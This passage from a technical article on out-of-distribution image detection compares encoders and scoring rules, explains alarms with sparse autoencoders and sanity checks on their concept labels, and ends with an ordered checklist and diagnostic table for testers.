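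With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DINOv2 was again the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images, at 92%, compared with 71% for CLIP and 63% for ResNet-50. This result supports the pattern, but it comes from the same encoders and pair of datasets. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a smaller DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis score averaged only 62% for held-out classes in specialised collections such as rocks and tissue. An encoder that separates everyday objects well may therefore fail on finer distinctions.

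The measures also depend on both the encoder and the scoring rule. On corrupted images, DINOv2's features gave an AUROC of 57% with the diffusion model but 87% with a nearest-neighbour score. The features contained information about the corruption, but the diffusion model's likelihood reflected little of it. A tester who changes the scoring rule therefore has to measure η² and Δμ again.

Bhuyan combines the encoders by raising an alarm when an image is unusual enough by any encoder's measure, with a threshold that accounts for the multiple tests. Removing DINOv2 from the combination lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 94% to 83%, and removing ResNet-50 lowered the AUROC for corrupted images from 96% to 83%. The combination suits users who want alarms for every kind of change. Users interested only in new content don't want alarms for corruption, so DINOv2's 57% on corrupted images is closer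 to what they want than ResNet-50's 98%.

### Which concepts drive an alarm?

A sparse autoencoder can help explain an individual alarm. This small network represents a layer's features as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Ideally, each item corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as fur or a grid pattern.

Karmacharya and colleagues trained these autoencoders on several layers of ImageNet classifiers. At each layer l, they compared an image's list of concept strengths, zₗ, with the average list μₗ for the class that the classifier had predicted:

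OOD score = −average over layers of (zₗ · μₗ) / (‖zₗ‖ ‖μₗ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The following invented example has one layer, and the classifier predicts "dog" for both images.

| | Muzzle | Fur | Pencil lines | Bushy tail | Similarity to the average dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average dog | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sketch of a dog | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.64 |
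| Photograph of a fox | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

The detector would flag the sketch much more readily than the fox. To find out why, a tester can change one concept at a time and recompute the similarity score. Restoring the fur raises the sketch's score to 0.86, and removing the pencil lines raises it to 0.80. The missing fur and the pencil lines therefore both lower the score, and both concern appearance rather than the kind of animal.

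To name the concepts, Karmacharya and colleagues showed a vision-language model the training images that activated each one most strongly and asked what the images had in common. A vision-language model then judged whether the most active concepts applied to each of 200 ID images, 200 with new content and 200 with a changed appearance. The concepts fitted ID images better than either kind of OOD image, especially in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that a mismatch in a later layer may result from a difference that arose in an earlier one.

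This test doesn't show which concepts caused an alarm. The autoencoders learned their concepts from known classes, so the concepts should fit new objects less well whether or not the detector flags those objects. Comparing flagged images with unflagged images of the same kind, or changing individual concepts as in the example, would be more informative.

Used as a detector with a vision transformer, the method had an average AUROC of 92.4% on eight datasets with new content, compared with 89.4% for the best existing method. Much of the gain came from images that look very different from ImageNet photographs, such as MNIST digits, where it scored 98.6% and the best existing method scored 94.7%. On the Hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the new classes are close to known ones, it only matched the best existing method, at 72.6%.

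*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its score rises when a text activates more concepts and when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's features less accurately.

Convincing concept labels aren't evidence that a network has learned those concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They then measured how well another model could predict where a concept would be active from its description. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. But concepts in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words.

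Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values. This lowered its interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also created artificial data from known concepts, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the fourth, which Karmacharya and colleagues use, recovered 43%.

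Neither study tested image classifiers, but a tester can run the same control on one by training a second autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and labelling its concepts the same way. If those labels fit the images equally well, they may describe patterns in the images that don't depend on what the network has learned.

### Order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, because their results may make the expensive ones unnecessary:

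1. **Pixel baselines.** Score the test images by compressed size, smoothness or the pixel mixture of Ahmed and Courville. This doesn't require a neural network.
2. **Random weights.** Run the detector on several untrained copies of the network.
3. **ID-only measures.** Compute the effective rank, and measure how the score responds to mild blur and noise.
4. **Oracle probe.** Collect labelled OOD examples and train a linear classifier on their features.
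5. **Paired edits.** Change content and appearance separately, with controls, and have people check the results.
6. **Sparse autoencoders.** Train one for each layer of interest, if the earlier tests leave an alarm unexplained.

The first two tests can reveal a faulty test set, which the tester should replace before continuing. If a pixel baseline has the same AUROC as the detector, that is only a warning, because the two may flag different images. The tester should also check whether their scores are correlated within the ID images and the OOD images separately.

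| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel baseline matches the detector, and their scores rise and fall together | The detector responds to low-level statistics | Use ID and OOD images from the same source, and measure again |
| Random networks are far from 50% on new classes | The two collections differ in contrast, sharpness or a similar property | Process all images identically, or replace the OOD images |
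| Oracle fails, detector fails | The features probably lack the information | Try a more flexible oracle and earlier layers, then another encoder or new training |
| Oracle succeeds, detector fails | The scoring rule misses the useful directions, or the reference data include the new class | Check the reference data, then try another score |
| Oracle fails, detector succeeds | The difference isn't linear, as when new images surround the known ones | Use a more flexible oracle |
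| Oracle and detector succeed, but content edits barely change the score | Both may be using a difference between the sources | Train and test the oracle on edited images and their controls |
| Controls raise the score as much as content edits do | The detector responds to traces of the editor | Use another editor, and give the controls the same processing |
| Style edits raise the score, but content edits don't | The detector responds to appearance | Find the concepts involved, then try another encoder or score |
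| Content edits raise many alarms, while style edits and controls raise few | The detector responds to this kind of content | Test other kinds of content and style |
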